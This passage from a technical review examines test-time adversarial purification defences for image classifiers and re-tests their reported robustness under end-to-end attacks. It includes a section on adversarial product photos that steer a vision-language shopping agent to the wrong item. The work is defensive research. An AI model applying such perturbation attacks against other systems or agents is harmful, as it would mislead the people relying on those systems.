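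SVHN looks like an exception because the stack beats its base even under the end-to-end attack, but that base is weak. It is the Madry model from the 2021 experiments, and it misclassifies about a third of unattacked house numbers. AutoAttack cut its accuracy to 10.5%, less than half the lowest figure that Hwang and colleagues had measured. Part of the stack's gain also came from an attack that stopped too early. When Croce and colleagues used 1,000 steps and ten restarts, the AID stack's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 25.0%, still 14.5 points above the base.

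Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training on SVHN can produce a classifier with over 40% robust and 86% clean accuracy. Retraining the base classifier would therefore help far more than adding AID to it.

### Four more add-ons on robust models

The other four defences with a robust base work in quite different ways. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, with AID for comparison. The last column is the stack's time to classify an image, as a multiple of the base model's.

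| Add-on | Base model | Stack, as first reported | Stack, re-tested | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AID-Purifier | 49.3% | 52.65% | 43.8% | 40× |
| Hedge Defense | 63.0% | 65.70% | 61.0% | 46× |
| Contrastive reversal | 59.4% | 63.83% | 58.4% | 407× |
| Stable neural ODE | 53.9% | 57.76% | 52.2% | 2× |
| Anti-adversary layer | 66.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% | 8× |

**Hedge Defense.** Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, started from the observation that attacks are fragile too. When they added random noise to attacked images, DeepFool's success rate against a TRADES model fell from 41.85% to 34.52%, and Square Attack's from 40.55% to 32.21%. PGD was much less sensitive. Their Hedge Defense replaces the noise with a calculated change δ. It begins at a random point within 8/255 of the incoming image x′ and takes 20 gradient steps towards

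max over |δ| ≤ 8/255 of Σ_c L(f(x′ + δ), c)

where the sum runs over all classes c. The sum is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, so raising it pushes the image away from undecided answers. Adversarial training tends to make the loss flatter for the true class than for the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues therefore expect an attack on all classes at once to dislodge a wrong answer more easily than a right one.

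Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two classes on a line. The true boundary is at 0, but the trained classifier puts it slightly too far to the right, at ζ. An attacker moves an image into the gap between 0 and ζ, where the classifier gives the wrong label. The slopes of the two class scores still change at 0, however, and the defence follows them to push the image back to the right, past ζ. The example shows how a purifier could correct a mistake without knowing the label, but it assumes that the slopes are right where the classifier is wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that when the true class has the steeper slope, Hedge Defense pushes in the same direction as the attacker.

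On a large robust model, Wu and colleagues reported that the purifier raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%. Under a stricter count, in which an image failed if any of nine attacks fooled the system, accuracy rose only from 66.15% to 68.61%. By design, these attacks did not account for the purifier. Wu and colleagues argued that a defence should not interfere while the attacker is generating examples, but an end-to-end test requires nearly the opposite. They also reported that the defence withstood several attacks that took it into account, but according to Croce and colleagues, the one equivalent to BPDA did not account for the random starting point.

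Croce and colleagues rebuilt Hedge Defense from the paper, since no official code was available. To generate attacks they used a shortened version with five steps, with BPDA for the gradient and EOT for the random start, and then tested the images on the full version with 20 steps. They did this for three base models:

| Base model | Base alone | Stack, purifier-blind | Stack, lower of blind and end-to-end |
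|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

Gains of three to nine points become a loss of two points, no change and a gain of 0.2. The loss is small for a test on 1,000 images, so it is safer to conclude that the purifiers don't help than that they do harm. The attack on a shortened copy may also have missed some weaknesses of the full defence.

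**Contrastive reversal.** *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) uses a contrastive loss, which needs no labels. A small network, trained on clean images, compares the base model's features for differently cropped or recoloured versions of the same picture. The loss is low when these features are similar to each other and different from those of other pictures. An attack on the classifier also raises this loss, even though the attacker doesn't target it, so the defence changes the image in 40 steps to bring it back down.

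The original attacks targeted only the base model. Mao and colleagues reported that the stack had 67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.83% under C&W. This is odd because AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, but the likely reason is that AutoAttack returns the clean image when it fails, as described earlier. Croce and colleagues got 67.0% with transferred AutoAttack images and 63.9% with APGD images that were always perturbed. The same APGD attack reduced the base model's accuracy to 59.4%, so the purifier did help against an attacker who ignored it. When the attack used BPDA and averaged 16 gradients per step, the stack's accuracy fell to 58.4%.

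The published code compares each image with the others in its batch, and in this test the attacker controlled all of them. Croce and colleagues also had to cut the batch from 512 images to 50, which may have weakened the defence. They therefore built another version that kept the comparison images separate and hidden from the attacker. In that version, the purifier did not improve on the base model even under purifier-blind attacks, so its benefit in the original test may have come partly from the batch set-up.

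**The stable neural ODE.** Kang and colleagues proposed this add-on in 2021. It replaces the last layer of a robust network and leaves the input unchanged, so it isn't a purifier. The new part treats the network's features as the starting point of a differential equation and evolves them for a fixed time. They trained the equation to have stable resting points, so that a small disturbance should die away before the final classification. This is the defence whose apparent 60.9% came mostly from clean images and fell to 52.2% under a proper transfer attack.

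The same thing happened on a larger model. The base had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and Kang and colleagues reported 71.28% with their layer. Croce and colleagues needed only perturbations computed on the base alone to lower this to 65.02%, below the base's own accuracy. Also counting AutoAttack's successes lowered it to 64.20%, the figure RobustBench now lists. RobustBench also lists a clean accuracy of 93.73%, against 92.23% for the base, so the layer seems to have improved accuracy on ordinary images but lost some robustness.

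**Anti-adversary layers.** Alfarra, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed a purifier that makes the classifier more confident in whatever answer it already gives. If ŷ(x) is the base model's answer for image x, the stack is

g(x) = f(x + γ), with γ chosen to minimise L(f(x + γ), ŷ(x))

In practice, the layer takes two gradient steps. Alfarra and colleagues present it as an advantage that the layer only raises the confidence of the top prediction, because images that the base classifies correctly then stay correct. The same property rules out any gain in robustness. If an attacked image x′ fools the base, ŷ(x′) is the wrong label, and the layer makes the classifier more confident in it. The stack and the base give the same answer for every input, so they have the same decision boundary and are fooled by exactly the same images. (Croce and colleagues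 saw rare exceptions caused by numerical error, which disappeared with smaller steps.)

The interaction score for such a layer is zero with any base model, because the layer adds nothing to either the robust model or the undefended one. The layer is therefore perfectly additive by the formula, so a zero score does not mean that both defences contribute something.

The reported 79.2% was therefore a result of gradient masking. When confidence is close to 100% almost everywhere, the loss is nearly flat and gives PGD little gradient to follow. Square Attack needs no gradient, but it has the same problem because it relies on confidence scores. Croce and colleagues instead used RayS, which uses only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% accuracy for both the base and the stack. APGD images computed on the base lowered both to 63.7%. This purifier-blind attack was the stronger test for this defence,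 and Alfarra and colleagues had themselves noted that it would get around the layer.

### How an added step can lower robust accuracy

Croce and colleagues measured the losses but did not run experiments to find their cause. The ranges used by the purifiers suggest that their changes add to the attacker's, as in the earlier example of a 14/255 shift, but this is an inference from the design and not a measured result. On CIFAR-10 the attacker may move each pixel by 8/255, giving x′. AID or Hedge Defense may then move it by a further 8/255, measured from x′ and not from the original image x, which the purifier never sees. So

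|g(x′) − x| ≤ |g(x′) − x′| + |x′ − x| ≤ 8/255 + 8/255 = 16/255

The image that the base model receives may therefore lie twice as far from the original as any it was trained on. The attacker can't choose the purifier's correction freely, but the correction depends on x′, which the attacker does choose. By searching over many versions of x′, the attacker can find one that the purifier moves further in a harmful direction.

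AID's range on CIFAR-100 is 16/255, so the final image may be as far as 24/255 from the original. If this distance is what reduces robustness, the loss should be greater on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Adding AID reduced the base model's robust accuracy by about 22% on CIFAR-100 and 11% on CIFAR-10 in relative terms, which fits, but the losses in percentage points are almost equal and the data sets differ in many other ways. A better test would vary the purifier's range on one model under an end-to-end attack and measure how far the images that fool the model end up from the originals.

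Wu and colleagues have some indirect evidence from purifier-blind attacks. They counted the images that Hedge Defense changed from a right answer to a wrong one. This number stayed fairly constant as the attack grew from small to 8/255. They concluded that these errors depend more on how much the defence changes the image than on the size of the attack.

A purifier may also need a base classifier that tolerates its corrections. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, tried corrections of different sizes and found that a range slightly larger than the attacker's worked best. They attributed this to training their network on noisy images, which let it handle the noise that purification adds. Adding a purifier to a finished model skips that training. Their jointly trained defence was still vulnerable, however. Croce and colleagues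 reduced its accuracy under attack from a reported 51.02% to 3.7% by averaging gradients over the intermediate images that the purifier produces.

The extra distance can't explain every loss, because the neural ODE never moves the input. A more general reason is that an image counts as robust only if the system classifies every version of it within ε correctly. To make another image robust, an add-on has to correct all the versions that fool the base without creating new errors, whereas a single new error that an attacker can find is enough to lose an image that was already robust. An add-on that corrects many more attacked images than it spoils can therefore still lower worst-case accuracy. A purifier-blind test mostly misses this, because it uses only one or a few versions of each image, all chosen for their effect on the base.

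### The price in computation

Hedge Defense needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes through the classifier for each image, and takes 46 times as long as the base. Contrastive reversal takes 407 times as long. Shi and colleagues' defence is the slowest of the nine, at 518 times, because it runs five purification steps for each of eleven possible ranges and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

A developer could use the extra computation to run a larger robust model instead. RobustBench lists two sizes of the network by Gowal and colleagues that Croce and colleagues used for Hedge Defense, the smaller with a robust accuracy of 62.76% and the larger with 65.87%. Going by the usual rule that computation grows with a network's depth and the square of its width, the larger one needs about six times as much as the smaller. It gains roughly three points of robust accuracy, while Hedge Defense needs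 46 times the computation and gains none. This comparison leaves out the work of training the larger network, and avoiding that work is the main attraction of an add-on.

Slow defences are also hard to test. An attack with 1,000 steps runs the purifier at least 1,000 times per image, and averaging over randomness multiplies that number. Some developers may have relied on attacks that ignored the purifier because they took less compute.

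Croce and colleagues suggest that a defence's extra computation could be an advantage if it forced the attacker to do even more. They still consider test-time defences a promising line of research and say their results do not refute the idea as a whole. Such methods have helped with natural changes in images, such as blur or noise, and a defence that adapts to each input has options that a fixed network lacks. Their best result without a robust base was a gain from 0% to 33.7%, using a purifier based on a score model, a relative of the diffusion purifiers, but this is still far below what adversarial training achieves. The case for the whole approach depends on what future designs might do, since none of the five add-ons meaningfully improved a robust CIFAR-10 model.

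### MeanSparse and add-ons that are easier to test

MeanSparse, an operator that Amini and colleagues placed inside already trained robust networks, doesn't run an optimisation on each image. It is fixed after training and involves no randomness, so an evaluator can attack the whole network directly, using BPDA to get past the flat parts of the operator.

The 75.28% that put MeanSparse at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is an AutoAttack score. RobustBench also records the lowest robust accuracy that anyone is known to have measured for each model. For MeanSparse this comes from APGD with BPDA:

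| Data set and base network | Base alone | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under the stronger attack, all three gains disappear, and each network ends up slightly below its own base. The gradient-free Square Attack was too weak to reveal this. The losses of 0.61 and 0.41 points are small, so the main finding is that MeanSparse has no demonstrated benefit under this attack. The loss of 2.13 points on the other CIFAR-10 model is harder to dismiss. On both data sets, the best known figures now rank the plain adversarially trained network first and its MeanSparse version second.

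Some additions to a finished model do keep most of their value, but they are used to recover clean accuracy. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of a robust network and an accurate one without further training. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists it at 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy under an attack adapted to the mixture. The robust network it appears to use has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. The mixture therefore gains nearly eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy, a much better trade-off than any of the purifiers above offered.

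## When cleaning the input makes the model worse

The add-ons that Croce and colleagues re-tested in 2022 lowered the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 models by at most 5.5 percentage points. Defense-GAN, an older purifier, lowered it by up to 37 points, even though the attacks did not take the purifier into account.

### Redrawing the image with Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on clean images and kept its generator G, which turns a short list of random numbers z into a picture. To purify an image x, they searched for

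z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

and passed G(z*) to the classifier. In most tests the search took 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. The classifier never receives the original image, only the closest picture the search could find among those the generator can make.

The generator's limits cap the accuracy of the stack, because anything it cannot reproduce is missing from the classifier's input, whether or not anyone attacked the image. The cap also applies to robust accuracy. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the worst attack cannot exceed clean accuracy.

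In theory the cap does no harm, since an ideally trained generator would reproduce clean images almost exactly. Samangouei and colleagues came close to this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One classifier had 99.7% accuracy on clean images and, with Defense-GAN, 98.8% under FGSM attack. They also warned that a poorly trained GAN would lower accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

Hwang and colleagues tested Defense-GAN on harder images, placing it in front of the same networks they used for AID-Purifier. The table shows the lowest accuracy (%) across the four attacks they ran that don't account for the purifier, without and with Defense-GAN.

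| Data set | Undefended | Madry | Zhang | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00 → 11.68 | 51.64 → 18.29 | 55.32 → 17.99 | 46.44 → 17.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 → 1.16 | 25.42 → 3.36 | 28.51 → 3.78 | 27.35 → 3.67 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.00 → 2.76 | 20.79 → 4.95 | 20.96 → 4.79 | 26.91 → 4.74 |
| SVHN | 0.01 → 41.89 | 22.63 → 28.42 | 36.72 → 38.60 | 46.17 → 43.42 |

On CIFAR-10, the three robust models scored almost nine points apart before the generator redrew the images and within 0.7 points of each other afterwards. A low cap on accuracy would produce this, but Hwang and colleagues did not publish the clean accuracy that would confirm it. They describe Defense-GAN as hard to train, so a better generator might have lowered accuracy less.

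House numbers are easier to generate, and on them Defense-GAN raised the Madry model's worst accuracy by almost six points. The benefit depends on the attack, however. Under PGD, adding Defense-GAN lowered the same model's accuracy from 38.17% to 28.59%. Adding AID-Purifier as well brought it back up to 32.29%, but AID-Purifier without Defense-GAN reached 49.85%, so removing Defense-GAN was the better remedy.

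The search's errors disturb the classifier, but they also hinder the attacker. The MNIST images that Athalye and colleagues built to defeat a perfect Defense-GAN failed against the real one because it did not reproduce them accurately enough. Their BPDA attack on the real version succeeded only 45% of the time.

### Robust models tolerate a purifier's mistakes

PixelDefend and AID make much smaller changes than Defense-GAN, but they still alter images that nobody has attacked. The clean accuracies that Hwang and colleagues measured show how much this costs:

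| Data set | Classifier | No purifier | With PixelDefend | With AID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 95.44 | 85.45 | 87.84 |
| | Madry | 88.72 | 87.31 | 88.28 |
| | Zhang | 84.49 | 83.41 | 84.59 |
| | Lee | 90.46 | 89.01 | 89.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | Undefended | 78.17 | 61.19 | 60.50 |
| | Madry | 64.69 | 62.90 | 61.25 |
| | Zhang | 56.90 | 55.43 | 54.56 |
| | Lee | 74.56 | 69.87 | 71.55 |
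| TinyImageNet | Undefended | 64.98 | 56.23 | 55.89 |
| | Madry | 58.44 | 57.65 | 58.58 |
| | Zhang | 50.28 | 49.53 | 50.23 |
| | Lee | 65.09 | 58.16 | 63.52 |
| SVHN | Undefended | 96.19 | 88.46 | 78.33 |
| | Madry | 67.39 | 74.56 | 89.20 |
| | Zhang | 94.98 | 93.03 | 93.04 |
| | Lee | 97.29 | 94.03 | 95.28 |

The undefended CIFAR-10 network loses ten points of accuracy with PixelDefend, nearly eight with AID, and 19 with both, which leaves it at 76.27%. The Madry model loses 1.4 points with PixelDefend and 0.4 with AID, and it still reaches 86.66% with both. With the NRP purifier, the undefended network loses 24.5 points and the Madry model loses 2.6.

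The likely explanation is that a purifier's mistakes are small perturbations, which adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. Song and colleagues suggested this for traces of an attack that survive purification, but it should apply equally to errors on clean images. AID can change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8/255, so a purified clean image stays within the range that standard adversarial training covers. Unlike an attacker, AID does not search that range for the most harmful change. On CIFAR-100, where AID's range is twice as large, adding AID lowered the robust models' accuracy by between 2.3 and 3.4 points, compared with less than one point on CIFAR-10. This is only weak support for the explanation, because the two data sets also differ in other ways.

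Part of the contrast could be an artefact, because the Madry model already misclassifies 11% of clean CIFAR-10 images and purification cannot lower its accuracy on those. But the PixelDefend results show that the robust models are also better at classifying purified images. PixelDefend works independently of the classifier, so all four networks receive the same purified images. The undefended network is 6.7 points more accurate than the Madry model on the original CIFAR-10 images but 1.9 points less accurate on the purified ones. On CIFAR-100, the Lee model goes from 3.6 points behind the undefended network to 8.7 points ahead after purification.

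This tolerance has limits. On TinyImageNet, PixelDefend lowered the Lee model's accuracy from 65.09% to 58.16%, a loss of 6.9 points, compared with 8.8 for the undefended network. NRP lowered the Lee model's accuracy by 9.7 points. The model had the highest robust accuracy on that data set, so resistance to attacks does not guarantee resistance to a purifier's errors. It also had the highest clean accuracy and may have relied on fine detail that PixelDefend removes, but nobody seems to have tested this.

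The Madry model on SVHN is the exception. AID raised its clean accuracy from 67.39% to 89.20%, and PixelDefend and NRP also raised it. AID's largest gains under attack were also on this model, which appears to have been badly trained.

The classifier's tolerance for small changes cannot help when the purifier changes what the picture shows. *NADD* (2026) calls this "purification error" and illustrates it with a diffusion purifier and two classes on a line, one centred at 1 and the other at −1. A sample starts near 1, the added noise pushes it towards the middle, and the denoising steps carry it to −1. The output is a clear example of the wrong class, so even a robust classifier will give it the wrong label. Adding more noise removes more of an attack but makes this error more common. Defense-GAN probably loses accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a similar reason, since a redrawn picture can differ from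 the original by far more than 8/255.

### How many inputs must be attacked before a purifier pays off

Most purifiers in these tests gave up some clean accuracy for robust accuracy, as does the later CARSO. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Let q be the share of inputs that someone has attacked, c the clean accuracy that the purifier costs and r the robust accuracy that it gains. Adding the purifier changes the overall accuracy by

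q · r − (1 − q) · c

Setting this to zero gives the break-even share:

q = c / (c + r)

For the Madry model with PixelDefend on CIFAR-10, c is 88.72 − 87.31 = 1.41 and r is 54.75 − 51.64 = 3.11. So q = 1.41 / 4.52, or about 31%. If attackers have tampered with fewer than 31% of the inputs, the model makes fewer mistakes without the purifier. The same calculation for some other pairs gives:

| Data set | Pair | Clean loss c | Robust gain r | Break-even share |
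|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended with PixelDefend | 9.99 | 29.41 | 25% |
| | Madry with PixelDefend | 1.41 | 3.11 | 31% |
| | Madry with AID | 0.44 | 1.01 | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Madry with PixelDefend | 1.79 | 1.92 | 48% |
| TinyImageNet | Lee with AID | 1.57 | 4.06 | 28% |
| | Lee with PixelDefend | 6.93 | 2.90 | 70% |

A robust model's tolerance lowers c. On CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training had already provided most of the gain PixelDefend could offer, so r fell even more than c, and the break-even share was slightly higher than for the undefended network.

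Few systems face attacks on a third of their inputs. But the formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, and a successful attack may do much more harm than an ordinary error. If it does w times as much harm, the break-even share becomes c / (c + w · r). With w = 10, the break-even share for the Madry model with PixelDefend falls from 31% to about 4%.

All these break-even shares rely on figures from Hwang and colleagues, whose attacks ignored the purifier. The clean loss c does not depend on the attack, but r does. When Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend and an adversarially trained model end to end, PixelDefend added no robustness. With r = 0, the break-even share is 100%, so the purifier avoids a net loss only if every input is an attack. For AID on the CIFAR-10 Madry model, Croce and colleagues measured an r of −5.5. The purifier then lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked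 images, so no share of attacked inputs can justify using it.

A developer can also use the formula to decide how strongly to purify. *PurSAMERE* (2026) introduces a purifier that moves an image within a chosen radius, and tests it on CIFAR-10 under a BPDA attack. Raising the radius from 2 to 2.5 cut clean accuracy from 91.18% to 88.45% and raised robust accuracy from 48.17% to 63.35%, which is a net gain if more than 15% of inputs are attacks. Raising it again to 3 gave 85.68% clean accuracy and 69.08% robust accuracy. This second step is a net gain only if more than 33% of inputs are attacks, because it lowers clean accuracy by about as much as the first but raises robust accuracy much less.

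Measurements like these may overstate how much strong purifiers improve robustness. BPDA usually relies on the purifier leaving images almost unchanged, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how far this holds for different purifiers. Blurring and JPEG compression change images little, whereas diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, and BPDA works much less well on them. So a purifier that changes its input a lot tends to lose a lot of clean accuracy, and its robustness gain tends to be overstated.

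### Cleaning web pages for AI agents

An AI agent that shops online has to read whole web pages, but most diffusion purifiers work on small square images of a fixed size. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much purification harms the performance of such an agent, which they built on the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. In one task, the agent had to pick a requested product from five on a 960 × 540 pixel page. In the other, TextVQA, it answered questions about text in photographs.

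Their main purifier was Divide-and-Conquer (DC), a diffusion method that adds more noise to the regions the model attends to most. When they shrank each input to 256 × 256 pixels before purifying it, as DC's own code does, accuracy on clean inputs fell by 35.7 points on TextVQA and 16.5 points on shop pages. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution with a faster version of DC reduced these losses to 4.0 and 3.0 points. The 4.0-point loss on TextVQA also required a vote over 20 purified copies of each photograph. Averaging the scores of four copies gave a loss of 10.8 points.

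The attacker could change one product photo by up to 64/255, a visible amount, and designed some of the changes to survive compression and rescaling. Without a defence, these attacks steered the agent to the wrong product on 43 of 60 pages. The fast version of DC kept 87.5% accuracy when the attacker did not know about it. JPEG compression, added noise and reduced colour depth kept at most 40.0%, with a similar loss of clean accuracy.

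Lin and colleagues then attacked the whole system, including the purifier. DC fell to 57.5% and JPEG to 8.3%. A version of DC with more noise outside the attended regions kept 80.8%, but it lost 5.3 points on clean inputs instead of 3.0. The figures under attack are upper bounds. When the researchers ran the attack for longer on 20 pages, DC lost only another 2.5 points, but a simpler purifier with the same noise everywhere lost 15.

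The defence therefore kept much of its gain against an attacker who knew about it. The undefended agent chose correctly on at most 28.3% of attacked pages, so r for the fast version of DC is at least 59 points against the unaware attacker and roughly 29 against the aware one. The break-even shares are about 5% and 9%, far better than for any pair in the table above. But the agent used an ordinary model with almost no robustness of its own, so a purifier had much more room to improve it. The results do not show what DC would add to an adversarially trained model.

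### Purifying only what looks suspicious

A purifier could avoid most of its clean cost by leaving clean inputs alone. This requires a gate, a test that decides which inputs to purify. Suppose the gate flags a share a of the clean inputs and a share d of the attacked ones, and that the flagged inputs are typical of their kind. The break-even share is then

q = a · c / (a · c + d · r)

With a = 5% and d = 90%, the figure for PixelDefend and the Madry model would drop from 31% to about 2.5%.

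Song and colleagues had already tried a simple gate in 2017. Their Adaptive PixelDefend left an image unchanged if its probability under their density model was above a threshold. On CIFAR-10, an FGSM-trained network had 91% clean accuracy alone, 88% with ordinary PixelDefend and 90% with the adaptive version. Under the strongest purifier-blind attack at 8/255, accuracy was 69% with the ordinary version and 70% with the adaptive one. But they chose the threshold with the possible attacks in mind, so the gate might have done worse against an unfamiliar attack.

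In *DDAD*, Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) test whole batches of images instead. They measure how far a batch's statistics differ from those of clean images, send batches that look clean straight to the classifier and denoise the rest. They argue that this should work even against an attacker who knows the defence, because they prove for a simplified two-class case that error on attacked images is at most error on clean images plus the distance between the two distributions. An attacker who made attacked images statistically indistinguishable from clean ones would therefore also make them harmless. They report better clean and robust accuracy than earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including under attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. However, the guarantee is weaker than it looks because the bound and the test use different measures of distance. The test's measure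 can be small when the bound's is large, so an attacker may be able to pass the test with images that still fool the classifier.

Adjusting the amount of noise to how suspicious each input looks also failed in the web-shop experiments. SSNI, a diffusion purifier that does this, kept 56.7% accuracy under attacks computed without the purifier, while a fixed amount of noise that lost the same accuracy on clean images kept 75.0%. According to Lin and colleagues, SSNI added too little noise because the smooth, visible perturbations resembled ordinary picture content.

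*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) describes a gate that uses the classifier's scores, rather than the input itself, to decide when to purify. The classifiers are detectors that separate genuine speech from computer-generated speech, and the attacker adds a faint perturbation to a fake recording so that it passes as genuine. The gate purifies each recording lightly and compares the detector's scores before and after. A successful attack is finely tuned, so light purification should lower the score back towards "fake", while an unattacked recording's score should barely change. If the score drops by more than a threshold set on unattacked recordings, the system purifies the original recording much more strongly. Otherwise the detector gets the original unchanged.

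The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a detector rejects genuine speech as often as it accepts fakes. For the AASIST detector on unattacked recordings, it was 1.17% without a defence, 4.11% when a diffusion purifier cleaned every recording, and 1.83% with the gate. Under a PGD attack not designed to get past the defence, it was 61.92% without a defence, 9.17% when every recording was purified, and 4.25% with the gate. The gate flagged 93% of attacked recordings and 5% of unattacked ones. With another detector, Res-TSSDNet, it flagged 24% of unattacked recordings, so the method does not suit every detector equally well.

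Part of the gain under attack comes from doing less damage to clean inputs. The error rate compares attacked fakes with unattacked genuine recordings, and strong purification damages the genuine recordings too. In a separate test on AASIST under the PGD attack, strongly purifying every input gave an error rate of 24.4%, while applying the same purification only to inputs the gate selected gave 9.3%.

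Most of this advantage disappeared when the attacker knew about the gate. The attacker kept the change in score just below the threshold, so the gate flagged only about a third of the attacked recordings. Under this attack, the error rate on AASIST was 64.17% without a defence, 26.67% with uniform purification and 25.00% with the gate. On a second detector, RawGAT-ST, the rates were 23.33%, 14.17% and 13.33%. The test used 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, so the gate's lead over uniform purification under attack amounts to one or two recordings of each kind. The gate still avoided nearly all of the accuracy loss that purification causes on clean recordings, but rounding the audio values more coarsely did better on AASIST under attack, with an error rate of 16.67%. The attack ran for only 20 steps and used BPDA, which tends to be weak against diffusion purifiers, and Kayhan and Yan expect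 that a longer attack could do more damage.

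## Diffusion purifiers in front of robust classifiers

Under an end-to-end attack on CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier keeps more than 40% accuracy behind a diffusion purifier, compared with 9% behind PixelDefend. Diffusion purifiers are therefore a better test of whether purification can improve a robust classifier. A few experiments that combined the two have reported gains, but they used weaker attacks than researchers have used on the purifiers alone.

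### How DiffPure cleans an image

Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022. It relies on an existing diffusion model, a network that has learned to predict the random noise in a noisy picture. DiffPure processes an image x′ in three steps:

1. It adds noise up to a chosen level. After T noise steps the image is x_T = √ᾱ · x′ + √(1 − ᾱ) · z, where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as T grows.
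2. It runs the diffusion model backwards. The network estimates the noise in the current image, DiffPure removes part of it, and the process repeats until no noise should be left. The original version takes 100 such steps on CIFAR-10 and adds a little fresh noise along the way.
3. The classifier labels the result.

To generate a new image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise, at about T = 1,000. DiffPure adds noise only up to T = 100, so the main content of the image survives. With the usual noise schedule, ᾱ is then about 0.90. A perturbation of up to 8/255 keeps about 95% of its size, but the added noise has a standard deviation of about 41/255, five times as large. Ideally, the perturbation is indistinguishable from the noise, so the network removes both.

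More noise hides the attack better but also destroys more of the picture. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using a faster version of DiffPure with five denoising steps:

| Noise steps T | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.38% | 91.21% | 91.01% | 89.84% | 89.45% | 87.89% |
| Robust accuracy | 42.16% | 43.75% | 44.53% | 47.85% | 48.43% | 49.02% |

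Going from 100 to 150 steps lowers clean accuracy by 4.5 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.9 points. By the break-even formula, the extra noise is a net benefit only if at least about 40% of inputs are attacks.

### Diffusion purifiers under exact-gradient attacks

Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% with one ordinary classifier and 71.29% with a larger one. They estimated the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the purification process and needs little memory. The estimate is so poor that when Du and colleagues repeated the adjoint attack on 100 images and purified each attacked image 50 times, the system still classified 91.67% of them correctly, against 93.33% without an attack.

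Li and colleagues computed the full gradient instead, as Du and colleagues later did. They attacked 512 images with 200 steps of PGD, averaging 20 gradients per step, and repeated the experiment three times. Robust accuracy fell to 45.83%. Doubling the number of steps or gradients did not lower it further. The attack requires 400,000 runs of the diffusion network for each image, which helps explain why earlier tests used shortcuts.

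Du and colleagues' 2026 figure of 42.75% came from 510 images and a smaller classifier. The sampling error is about two points, so the two groups' results broadly agree. Du and colleagues also tested two other kinds of purifier. One is a discrete version of diffusion, which uses a fixed sequence of noise levels, while the type used in DiffPure treats the noise level as continuous. The other is an energy-based purifier, which uses a network that gives plausible pictures a low score and changes the image in 1,500 small, noisy steps towards a lower score. The figures below average the system's answer over 50 purified copies of each image.

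| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | 93.33% | 86.08% | 42.75% |
| Discrete diffusion | 92.94% | 76.47% | 35.29% |
| Energy-based | 85.69% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

BPDA misses most of the weaknesses of all three. The 6.08% is for a version of the energy-based purifier that Du and colleagues retrained with smoother activation functions, because the original network gives almost no usable gradient. The original scored 53.5% under BPDA, close to the smooth version's score, so it may well be just as weak.

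On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, they used 100 images and ε = 4/255. Robust accuracy with continuous diffusion was 22% for one classifier and 34% for another, compared with the 40.93% and 44.39% that Nie and colleagues had reported. Because the sample was so small, the sampling error is four to five percentage points.

A strong adversarially trained classifier does much better at this. In Li and colleagues' tests, Wang and colleagues' 2023 model kept 70.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. With one part at about 71% and the other at 42%, the interaction score cannot exceed −13, so the useful test is whether the stack beats the robust classifier alone.

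### Noise as the source of robustness

If the attacker knew the noise z in advance, adding it would give little protection. The purifier and classifier would form one fixed function, and the attacker could search for a perturbation that fools it with that particular noise. Fresh noise on every run forces the attacker to find one perturbation that works for most draws, which is harder.

Several results suggest that this noise does more for robustness than the long denoising process. When Li and colleagues cut the faster version of DiffPure from five denoising steps to one, its robust accuracy went from 42.2% to 43.0%. That version adds no fresh noise while it denoises. With 100 steps, its robust accuracy was 41.21%, compared with 45.83% for the original version, which does add fresh noise. The fresh noise therefore raised robust accuracy by about 4.6 points, but it lowered clean accuracy from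 93.50% to 90.49%.

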